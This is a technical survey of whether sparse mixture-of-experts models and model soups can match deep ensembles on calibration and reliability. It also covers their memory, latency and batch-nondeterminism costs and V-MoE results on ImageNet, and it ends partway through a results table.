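# Sparse Mixtures of Experts and Model Soups as Cheaper Substitutes for Ensembles

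## How ensembles improve reliability, and how reliability is measured

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained neural networks, called its members. Ensembles are usually more accurate than their individual members, and their predicted probabilities tend to be more trustworthy, especially on data unlike the training data. However, an ensemble of M members needs about M times as much computation as one network.

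Two designs that use less compute than an ensemble also combine many sets of weights, the numbers a network learns in training. A sparse mixture of experts holds many parallel sub-networks inside one model and uses only a few of them on each input. A model soup averages the weights of several networks into one network of the same size. How much of an ensemble's reliability either design can keep depends on what makes the ensemble reliable.

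### Three ways of combining models

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$, and suppose there are M trained networks with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. An ensemble averages their outputs:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x;\theta_m).$$

Weight averaging, the operation behind model soups, takes the mean inside the function:

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=f\!\left(x;\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\right).$$

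Averaging networks' weights can give a different result from averaging their outputs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$ computes $f(x)=x$ both when $a=b=1$ and when $a=b=-1$. An ensemble of these two networks also returns $x$, but averaging their weights gives $a=b=0$ and an output of zero for every input. Soup recipes reduce this risk by fine-tuning every network from the same pre-trained model.

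A sparse layer works on an intermediate value $h$ inside the network (in a language model, the vector that stands for one token, a word or piece of a word). If $E_1,\dots,E_N$ are the experts, the layer computes

$$y(h)=\sum_{k\in T_K(h)} g_k(h)\,E_k(h),$$

where $g_k(h)$ is the weight that a small learned function, the router, gives to expert $k$, and $T_K(h)$ is the set of the K experts with the highest router scores. This looks like a weighted ensemble, but the sum combines intermediate values, which later layers go on to transform, and the mixing weights change with the input. Training also fits the experts and the router together. A member of an ensemble could do the whole task alone, and an expert could not.

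For a classifier, "averaging predictions" can mean averaging either logits or probabilities. Logits are the real-valued scores the network first computes for each class, and the softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles for estimating uncertainty and averaged the probabilities. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, say that averaging probabilities is far more common in the literature. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) instead defines a deep ensemble by its averaged logits.

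Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescaling it to sum to one. This gives a very confident member more influence than averaging probabilities does. If two members give a class 0.999 and 0.5 in a two-class problem, averaging the probabilities yields 0.75 and averaging the logits yields about 0.97. The choice therefore shifts confidence and calibration, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their review of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. From here on, an ensemble averages probabilities unless otherwise stated.

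### Calibration, likelihood and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. The classifier is calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right: of all the predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_S$ by confidence and computes

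$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is the mean confidence there.

Calibration is separate from the ability to tell which predictions are doubtful. Suppose a two-class model makes 100 predictions at 99% confidence, of which 91 are right, and another 100 at 90% confidence, of which 75 are right. Its confidence ranks the two groups correctly, because errors are nearly three times as common in the second, so someone with time to check only half the predictions would know which half to check. But the confidences are too high by 8 and 15 points, which gives an ECE of 11.5%. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on held-out data, can correct this. A temperature of 2 turns 99% into 91% and 90% into 75% without changing the order of the predictions.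 A model that gave all 200 predictions 83% confidence would have the opposite problem. Its ECE would be zero, since 166 of them are right, but its confidences would be no help in finding the errors.

For that reason ECE is a poor measure on its own. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that it is not a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probabilities. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a proper scoring rule. It is the average over the test set of $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability given to the correct class, so lower is better. However, very small probabilities can dominate it, as the same paper notes. The Brier score is also proper and does not have this problem. It is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the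 vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

All these measures need correct labels. Under a distribution shift, such as blurred or noisy versions of familiar images, the labels still apply, so researchers can measure how much accuracy and calibration worsen. An input from outside the known classes has no correct label, and the best a model can do is give a highly uncertain prediction. Out-of-distribution detection uses an uncertainty score to separate such inputs from familiar ones. A common score is the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability. Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a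 badly calibrated model can still have a high AUROC.

### Why averaging probabilities lowers the NLL

For a single test input, let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct class. The function $-\log$ is convex: a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality holds that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so

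$$-\log\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)\ \le\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(-\log p_m\bigr).$$

The left side is the ensemble's NLL on this input and the right side is the mean of the members' NLLs. Since the inequality holds for every input, it holds for the average over the test set. The two sides are equal only if all members give the correct class the same probability.

Suppose three members assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Their losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61, with a mean of about 0.74. The averaged probability is 0.567, and its loss is about 0.57. Most of the gain comes from the third member, because the logarithm penalizes a confident mistake heavily and averaging dilutes it. The first member still beats the ensemble on this input. The theorem guarantees only that the ensemble's loss is no higher than the members' mean loss, so the best member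 can do better, though nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given input.

Averaging logits carries the same guarantee, because the NLL is also convex in the logits. In a two-class version of the example, the averaged logits give the correct class a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. For the Brier score, Abe and colleagues show that the ensemble improves on its members' mean score by exactly the variance of their predictions, summed over classes. In the same two-class example, the members' mean Brier score is 0.540 and the ensemble's is 0.376, and the difference of 0.164 is the variance. The improvement on these scores thus comes entirely from disagreement among members, also called diversity. Accuracy has no such guarantee, and averaging can make the ensemble wrong even when most members are right. If three members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of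 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the ensemble gives it 0.40 and is wrong.

### What averaging does to confidence

Entropy is concave, so Jensen's inequality runs the other way, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is at least the average of the members' entropies. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, use this to explain why ensembles are less confident than their members. The same effect appears in confidence measured as the top probability. In the two-class example, the members have confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 (the third in the wrong class), a mean of 0.77, while the ensemble's confidence is 0.57. The ensemble's mean confidence can never exceed that of its members, and it is lower wherever they favour different classes. The difference between the ensemble's entropy and the members' average entropy is also a common estimate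 of epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty due to what the model has not learned.

Lower confidence helps when the members are overconfident, as neural networks often are, but does harm when they are already calibrated. The mean confidence of calibrated members equals their mean accuracy. Their ensemble is no more confident than that but is usually more accurate, which makes it underconfident on average. Rahaman and Thiery's results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, show this pattern.

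| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble first, then temperature-scaled | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

The networks were overconfident without temperature scaling, and pooling them cut the calibration error from 9.8% to 5.9%. Most early studies used unscaled networks, which is why ensembling became known for calibrating models by itself. When each network's temperature was fitted before pooling, pooling raised the error from 2.1% to 13.2%, because accuracy rose by 7.6 points while confidence fell.

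The remedy is to average the members' probabilities into $\bar p$, then calibrate the average by fitting a single temperature $\tau$ on held-out data to minimise the NLL of $\text{softmax}(\log \bar p/\tau)$. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best $\tau$ was consistently below one, which sharpens the prediction and corrects the underconfidence. Fitting one shared temperature while pooling worked about as well.

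The effect was stronger when training data was scarce. They trained networks on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. They used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. On test images with added noise, single networks had an ECE of 6.6%, the plain ensemble 15.1% and the ensemble calibrated after pooling 1.7%. These results cover only one kind of corruption. The method also needs a held-out set, because fitting the temperature on the training images did not work.

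### The early evidence under distribution shift

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the full training set, so the members differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Giving each member its own random resample of the data made results worse, plausibly because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They also trained on slightly perturbed inputs, an optional step that mattered less as the ensemble grew. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959. Five members lowered these to 19.1% and 0.809, and ten lowered them to 18.7% and 0.789, so five members gave nearly nine tenths of the NLL improvement that ten did.

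They then took networks trained on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters, for which no digit is the right answer. As the ensemble grew, the entropy of its predictions on letters rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, a less compute-intensive method that switches off random units of one network and averages several passes. Networks trained only on ImageNet's dog images behaved similarly when shown images of other things.

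Ovadia and colleagues ran a larger test, comparing ten-member ensembles with several other methods on images, text and advertising data. They corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. When the corruption was mild, the methods had similarly low ECE. As it grew, ensembles kept the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE, while the ECE of a temperature-scaled single network rose sharply because a temperature fitted on clean images does not carry over to degraded ones. Five members were enough for most of the gain, though ensembles of up to 50 still helped a little.

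Ensembles were not the best method in every test. Stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, performed best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, despite its lower accuracy on clean digits. On images of letters, most of the methods still gave high-confidence answers, so ensembles were better at expressing uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs only in comparison with methods that did so poorly.

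### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble has more weights than any one of its members, and this extra capacity might explain the results. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters, the pattern detectors in each layer, in single networks. The wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated at medium and high shift. The check was modest, however, because doubling the filters multiplies a network's weights by about four, while a ten-member ensemble has ten times as many weights as a single network.

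Abe and colleagues asked instead whether an ensemble is more reliable than a single network that performs equally well on ordinary test data, and found no sign that it is. They first looked at diversity, which people often credit with raising an ensemble's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the sum of its members' average uncertainty and their diversity. Diversity rose on shifted data, but it was nearly identical for familiar and shifted images on which the members' average uncertainty was the same. The differences were within a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The rise came from each member becoming less certain, which also happens with a single network.

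Next they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier, with one wider network that had about the same Brier score. The ensemble and the wide network improved over a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

The broadest evidence comes from a plot of performance on shifted data against performance on ordinary data for 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models. Accuracy on one closely predicts accuracy on the other, and ensembles fell on the same line as single networks. The same held for NLL, Brier score and a squared-error measure of calibration, and for ensembles that mixed different architectures. ECE could not be used in this comparison because a single network's ECE on ordinary data is a poor predictor of its ECE under shift.

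The claim is that an ensemble is more reliable because it is a better predictor. This is consistent with the finding that ensembles beat their own members under shift, which the same experiments confirmed. It may also fit Ovadia and colleagues' results for wider networks, since a wider network that does no better on ordinary data should not be expected to do better under shift. If the claim is right, a substitute that uses less compute but matches an ensemble's ordinary test scores should match most of its reliability too. The evidence covers only image classifiers, and Abe and colleagues concede that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They also leave practitioners to judge which is cheaper, given their computing budgets.

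The benefit also varies with the task. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that on classic vision benchmarks, ensembles assign test labels a likelihood roughly 20% higher than a single model does. (For the five-member ImageNet ensemble above, the gain works out to 16%.) For networks that classify the nodes or edges of a graph, the gain was under 1%, and it was not noticeably larger with ten members or on shifted data. Fine-tuning is also unfavourable to ensembles because, according to *Asymmetric Duos*, members that start from one pre-trained model tend to settle in the same region of low loss and so lack the diversity an ensemble needs.

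In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still rank deep ensembles as the standard for uncertainty quality. They attribute this to training each member from a separate random start, which leads members to distinct solutions that methods built around one network do not reach. They cite Abe and colleagues' result as a caution, but summarise it as showing that much of the benefit is recoverable with less computation, which is a stronger claim than Abe and colleagues make. Their comparison of methods does not include a larger plain network, so it does not settle the dispute. They ask that future studies compare methods using equal computation, because much of ensembles' apparent lead has come from M times as much training.

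## The cost of running an ensemble, a sparse model and an averaged model

An ensemble requires memory for its weights, arithmetic for each input, and training. Sparse models and soups reduce different requirements. Mistral Large 4, a language model that the French company Mistral AI released with open weights in October 2026, is a useful test case because it is very large and very sparse.

Mistral AI's product page, *Mistral Large 4*, describes the model as an open-weight mixture of experts but gives no parameter counts. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* cites Mistral's technical documentation, which lists about 1,050 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* takes the same active count from the model card and adds that each token uses four of 128 experts plus one expert shared by all tokens. The earlier figure of 49 billion active parameters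 in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* is for the preview version of early October.

### Memory, arithmetic and training

Processing one token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition, or about 104 billion FLOPs for Large 4. This estimate excludes the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The table compares Large 4 with a hypothetical dense model with 52 billion weights, an ensemble of four such models, and a soup of four.

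| Model | Stored weights (billions) | FLOPs per token (billions) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense model | 52 | 104 | One run |
| Ensemble of four | 208 | 416 | Four runs |
| Sparse model (Large 4) | 1,050 | 104 | One run with 1,050 billion weights in memory |
| Soup of four | 52 | 104 | One pre-training run, four fine-tuning runs |

The sparse model, Mistral Large 4, does as much arithmetic as one dense model but needs about 20 times the memory, which is five times what the four-member ensemble needs. At 8 bits per weight, the dense model occupies 52 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, while Large 4 occupies more than a terabyte. Journal du Net, in *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, reported plans for 8-bit and 4-bit versions that run on four to eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 GPUs, which have much more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU.

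Large 4's ratio of total to active parameters is not unusual. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* lists 119 billion parameters with 6 billion active, also a ratio of about 20. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active for the previous large model, a ratio of about 16.

The arithmetic needed to train a sparse model also scales with its active parameters. A training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, because the backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, takes about twice as much as the forward pass. But training requires holding every weight in memory, and the usual optimisers store two more numbers for each one, so the hardware is expensive despite the saving in arithmetic.

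A soup of four fine-tuned models takes as much compute to run as one dense model, but as much to train as an ensemble of the same four, because all four have to be fine-tuned before they are averaged. Training the soup takes less compute only in comparison with an ensemble whose members were each pre-trained separately, which is also the most diverse kind of ensemble. The extra fine-tuning runs need no additional compute if they have already been done, for instance in a search for good training settings.

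The models in the four rows differ in quality. A sparse model is usually more accurate than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so developers accept the extra memory use. The table shows what each design needs to run, but not how large a dense model or ensemble would have to be to match Large 4.

### Why FLOPs are not latency

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. To keep its GPUs busy, a server decodes many requests together in a batch, generating one token per request at each step.

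During decoding, a GPU often spends more time loading weights from its main memory into its processing units than doing arithmetic with them. With a dense model, the GPU loads the weights once for the whole batch, so adding requests takes almost no extra time until the arithmetic takes as long as the loading. With a sparse model, different tokens use different experts, and the GPU must load the weights of each additional expert.

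Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, describe this with a simple model of one layer. An expert that receives no tokens takes no time. An expert that receives $n$ tokens takes $b+an$, where $b$ is the time to fetch its weights and $a$ the time to process one token. If a batch of B tokens uses K experts per token and T different experts in all, the layer takes

$$bT+aBK.$$

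A FLOP count measures only the second term. When each expert receives few tokens, the first term is much larger than the second, and the time depends mainly on T.

The expected value of T is easy to find if the router sends each token to K of the layer's E experts uniformly at random and independently of the other tokens. A given token misses a given expert with probability $1-K/E$, and all B tokens miss it with probability $(1-K/E)^B$. Adding up over the E experts gives

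$$\mathbb{E}[T]=E\left(1-\left(1-\frac{K}{E}\right)^{B}\right).$$

In a model with 32 experts that uses two per token, a batch of 32 tokens loads about 28 experts. Oncescu and colleagues give the example of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba whose sparse versions use eight of 128 experts per token. A batch of 16 tokens loads about 82 of them, ten times as many as a single token. Real routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, which lowers the count, so the formula is best read as an upper estimate.

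The formula also allows a rough comparison between Large 4 and the ensemble of four. The 124 experts not used for a given token contain the 998 billion inactive parameters, so each expert has about 8 billion across all layers. The remaining 20 billion or so, including those in the shared expert, are used at every step.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts loaded per layer | Weights read by the sparse model (billions) | Weights read by four dense models (billions) |
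|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 52 | 208 |
| 8 | 29 | 250 | 208 |
| 32 | 82 | 680 | 208 |
| 128 | 126 | 1,030 | 208 |

For a single request, the sparse model reads a quarter as many weights as the ensemble, in line with the FLOP count. When about seven or more requests are processed together, it reads more than the ensemble, and at 128 it reads about five times as many. This doesn't necessarily slow its answers, because a model spread across eight GPUs can read from all eight at once, but those GPUs are part of the cost. An ensemble can also run its members in parallel on separate GPUs, which takes little longer than running one member but still uses four times the hardware.

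The sparse model regains the advantage at very large batch sizes. Oncescu and colleagues estimate that an expert needs on the order of 100 tokens before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each Qwen3 expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens on average, so the batch has to reach about 1,600 tokens. Large 4, whose experts each receive one token in 32, would need about 3,200. Prefill easily reaches these sizes because it processes whole prompts at once, so the ensemble's fourfold arithmetic takes four times as long there.

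Oncescu and colleagues found that the time spent in the sparse layers of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose with the number of experts in use. When they changed the routing so that a batch of 16 loaded fewer experts, decoding time in those layers fell by 39% on that model and by 15% on a 235-billion-parameter one. They reported no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

### How other requests can change an answer

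Batching also affects a sparse model's output. In some sparse designs, the output for one request depends on the other requests in the batch even with exact arithmetic, whereas in a dense model it could depend on them only through rounding errors.

One cause is expert capacity. To stop a popular expert from holding up the whole batch, a designer can cap the number of tokens each expert processes, usually at a fixed multiple $c$ of the average load:

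$$\text{capacity}=c\,\frac{KB}{E}.$$

When an expert is full, the layer drops any more tokens routed to it. A dropped token misses that expert's contribution, and if all its experts are full, it passes through the layer unchanged. In the earlier example, with 32 experts, two per token and a batch of 32 tokens, the average load is two tokens per expert, and $c=1.5$ sets the cap at three. Even if the router chose experts uniformly at random, about 14% of them would receive more than three tokens, and the layer would drop about 10% of all assignments. Which tokens lose an expert depends on the rest of the batch, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

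*Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another design, expert-choice routing, in which each expert processes a fixed number of tokens, those that score highest for it. This balances the load perfectly, but which experts process a token then depends on how the other tokens score.

Many current models avoid both problems. As Oncescu and colleagues describe it, the routing rule in Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 sends each token to its K highest-scoring experts, regardless of how many other tokens those experts receive. Under that rule, the layer drops no tokens unless the serving software adds its own cap.

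Serving software can also deliberately make routing depend on the batch to save time. The method behind Oncescu and colleagues' speed-up guarantees each token its few highest-scoring experts, then adds lower-ranked ones only if other tokens in the batch have already caused the GPU to load them. With three guaranteed experts and these additions, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 81.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, close to its 85.0% with normal routing. With the three experts alone, it scored 17.5%. A request on an otherwise idle server would get only those three, because there would be no other tokens to load more. Guaranteeing five experts raises the score without additions to 81.9%, against 83.6% with them, so the batch then hardly matters on this test. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the gap remains wide, at 53.5% against 66.1%.

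### Rounding errors and close routing decisions

Even a model that drops no tokens can give different answers in different batches. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With rounding to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101. GPU software often uses the order that is fastest for the current batch size, so a request's intermediate values shift slightly with the number of other requests in the batch.

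Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, identified this as the main reason language models give varying answers to identical requests. In a passage from their post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), quoted by Willison (2025), they argue that the load on a server varies unpredictably and the batch size varies with it, on GPUs and other chips alike. Morph, a software vendor, reports in its summary of the work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs and that a fixed order of addition made them all match.

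This also affects dense models. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, a tiny change matters only if two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model that picks "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, after which the two texts can diverge.

A sparse model adds a similar decision in every sparse layer, for every token. If a router that picks four experts scores the fourth and fifth at 0.1201 and 0.1200, a shift of 0.0002 can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. The swapped expert usually has the smallest mixing weight of those chosen, which limits the damage, but the output can still change by far more than the rounding error that caused the swap. Near-ties seem to be common. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that small, meaningless noise changed a standard router's choices, and that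 some layers were much more sensitive than others.

The most direct comparison of a dense and a sparse model is small. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that varied only the batch around a request. The dense Qwen3-8B gave one distinct output and the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two. An earlier version of the test found two and four, respectively, but those counts did not reproduce under stricter conditions. Changed routing is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the test did not confirm it because it did not record which experts the router chose.

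The same work did track routing when it compressed the sparse model's weights from 16 bits with AWQ, a common compression method. The highest-scoring expert changed in about 31% of cases, and the set of chosen experts changed in at least one position in about 87%. The router's weights stayed at full precision, so the changes came from small errors in the values that reached it. Compression causes much larger errors than a change of batch size does, so these percentages don't estimate the effect of batching alone. They matter for cost because compression is the obvious way to reduce a sparse model's memory use.

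Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, traced how a rounding difference leads to a different text. Zhu used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model that sends each token to six experts plus a shared one. Six outputs can be added in 720 orders, all mathematically equivalent. At one layer, Zhu changed only the order and rounding of this sum, then let the model continue the text with greedy decoding. Under one rounding scheme, the 720 orders led to 10 different continuations. Under another, they fell into 360 groups, with identical sums within each group. For a Chinese prompt about a friend's phone call, 202 of these groups led to a text about layoffs, 113 to one about hiring and 45 to something else.

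The effect could also take time to appear in the text, because two runs could produce the same next token but hold different internal values, which the attention layers stored and used later. In a wider test on 50 prompts, Zhu chose the order that disturbed each layer's output most. The text had changed for 12 prompts after eight tokens and for 36 after 32.

These experiments show that the order of addition can change a sparse model's routing, but not how often it does so in practice, because Zhu ran them on a single CPU and imposed the orders by hand. The effect also depended on the rounding scheme. In a test of 192 combinations of prompt and order, three of the four schemes changed the routing every time, while the fourth always preserved the model's normal routing and text.

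Software can remove the dependence on batch size by always adding numbers in the same order, but it then cannot use the fastest method for each batch. According to *IsoMoE* (2026), turning on this mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program, lowered the throughput of Llama-3 models by up to 52%. Llama-3 models are dense, so the figure does not show how much the mode would slow a sparse model. A loss of that size roughly doubles the hardware needed per token, as does replacing one model with an ensemble of two.

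## Sparse vision models compared with ensembles on ImageNet

A sparse model does far less arithmetic per request than an ensemble, so it would be a good substitute if it were equally reliable. Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles* (2021). They compared V-MoE, a sparse image classifier, with its dense counterpart and with ensembles of both. As far as they knew, nobody had measured V-MoE's calibration before.

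### How V-MoE works

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Riquelme, Puigcerver et al., 2021) introduced V-MoE, a sparse version of the Vision Transformer (ViT), which is a dense image classifier. ViT cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network processes each token separately. In some blocks, V-MoE replaces this network with a sparse layer of 32 experts, each a network of the same shape.

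For a token $h$, the router computes the mixing weights

$$g(h)=\text{top}_K\bigl(\text{softmax}(Wh+\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1/32, and $\text{top}_K$ keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Because the softmax comes first, the K remaining weights add up to less than one, and a lower-ranked expert can have a very small weight. The router chooses experts for each patch, so different parts of one photograph can pass through different experts.

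Riquelme and colleagues pre-trained their models on JFT-300M, which has about 305 million images with noisy labels in 18,291 classes. They compared a large V-MoE with 3.4 billion weights to the biggest ViT, which has 656 million. The V-MoE had higher precision on JFT-300M (57.7% against 56.7%) and used about half the training compute. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the ViT had higher accuracy (88.1% against 87.4%). The biggest V-MoE in the same family reached 88.4%, but it had 11 times as many weights as the ViT and took about a third more compute to train.

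Allingham and colleagues started from models pre-trained on JFT-300M and fine-tuned them on ImageNet and smaller datasets. They used four sizes, small (S), base (B), large (L) and huge (H), with patches of 14, 16 or 32 pixels a side. B/32, for example, is the base model with 32-pixel patches. Smaller patches mean more tokens per image and so more computation. To save compute, the researchers put sparse layers only near the end of the network, two in most sizes and five in H. Results are averages over eight fine-tuning runs for most single models and five for ensembles and H models.

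They also searched more fine-tuning settings than Riquelme and colleagues had, which helped the dense model more than the sparse one. ViT-S/32 rose from 73.7% to 76.3% accuracy, and V-MoE-S/32 from 77.1% to 78.9%. At test time, they set each expert's capacity to eight times the average load, so experts should rarely have dropped tokens for lack of capacity.

With one expert per token, V-MoE needs only 3% to 8% more FLOPs than a ViT of the same size, but it needs much more memory. At size B/16, V-MoE has 393 million weights and ViT has about 100 million.

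### More experts per token or more members

A sparse layer already combines several sub-networks, so one might expect an ensemble of sparse models to gain little. To test this, Allingham and colleagues built ensembles of V-MoE-S/32 and varied both K, the number of experts per token, and M, the number of members. They kept 32 experts in each sparse layer and fine-tuned all the members of an ensemble from one pre-trained model. For each combination they computed the gain in log-likelihood (the fall in NLL) per extra unit of arithmetic,

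$$\frac{\text{LL}(K,M)-\text{LL}(1,1)}{\text{FLOPs}(K,M)-\text{FLOPs}(1,1)}.$$

Increasing K, the number of experts per token, helped, and so did increasing M, the number of ensemble members, at every value of K. Raising K first improved likelihood more per FLOP, because an extra expert adds work only in the sparse layers, while an extra member repeats the whole network. At this size, a second expert per token adds 22% to the FLOPs, compared with 100% for a second member.

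Ensembling also improved V-MoE about as much as it improved ViT, which has no routing. This held for most measures and model sizes, though the pattern was less regular on corrupted images. Larger ensembles of the smallest models also sometimes had worse ECE and out-of-distribution detection. If routing already supplied what an ensemble adds, V-MoE should have gained less than ViT from extra members.

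The case for raising K first is weaker at larger sizes. In their main experiments, Allingham and colleagues fine-tuned every V-MoE from a model pre-trained with K=2, and obtained these NLLs on ImageNet:

| Size | One V-MoE, K=1 | One V-MoE, K=2 | Two V-MoEs, K=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.834 | 0.829 | 0.807 |
| B/32 | 0.642 | 0.638 | 0.620 |
| B/16 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.519 |
| L/32 | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.533 |
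| L/16 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.450 |
| H/14 | 0.426 | 0.428 | 0.403 |

Using a second expert per token lowered the NLL slightly at the two model sizes that need the least compute and not at all at the other four, even though the pre-training should have favoured K=2. Adding a second ensemble member lowered it at every size, by 0.014 to 0.027. Even at S/32, the two gave about the same gain per FLOP in this experiment. The earlier experiment used only S/32 and pre-trained a separate model for each K, so the advice based on it may not apply to larger models or to people who start from an existing checkpoint.

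Another test kept the total number of experts per sparse layer at 32 but divided them among separately pre-trained models of size B/32. With one expert per token, a single model with all 32 experts had an NLL of 0.642, an ensemble of two models with 16 experts each had 0.588, and an ensemble of four with eight each had 0.577. Individual models did worse with fewer experts, but averaging their predictions more than made up for it. The ensembles were larger overall, because each model had its own copy of the layers outside the experts.

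These last ensembles had an advantage over the ones in the table, because their members did not share pre-training. Allingham and colleagues measured diversity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, which is zero when two predictions $p$ and $q$ are identical, and averaged it over test images and pairs of members. For two B/32 V-MoEs with 32 experts each, using separately pre-trained members instead of members that shared a pre-trained model raised diversity from 0.073 to 0.214 and lowered the NLL from 0.620 to 0.588. Two separately pre-trained members also beat four that shared pre-training, which had an NLL of 0.607. Most of the comparisons with ensembles in this work therefore use the weaker kind, which takes less compute to train.

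A larger single network was often the better use of compute. The ensemble of four B/32 V-MoEs with shared pre-training needed about 21% more arithmetic than one dense ViT-L/32, which had a much lower NLL of 0.556. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' argument that one larger model can replace an ensemble, although the larger model takes more compute to pre-train. The ensemble had a slightly better ECE, at 2.1% against 2.5%.

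### Reliability of the sparse and dense models

The next table compares ViT with V-MoE at K=1. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C, which includes 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The last column is the ECE of an ensemble of two V-MoEs with shared pre-training.

| Size | NLL: ViT | NLL: V-MoE | NLL on corrupted images: ViT | NLL on corrupted images: V-MoE | ECE (%): ViT | ECE (%): V-MoE | ECE (%): two V-MoEs |
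|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 0.907 | 0.834 | 2.309 | 2.171 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| B/32 | 0.688 | 0.642 | 1.689 | 1.568 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| B/16 | 0.565 | 0.533 | 1.515 | 1.355 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| L/32 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 1.255 | 1.246 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| L/16 | 0.473 | 0.464 | 1.114 | 1.050 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
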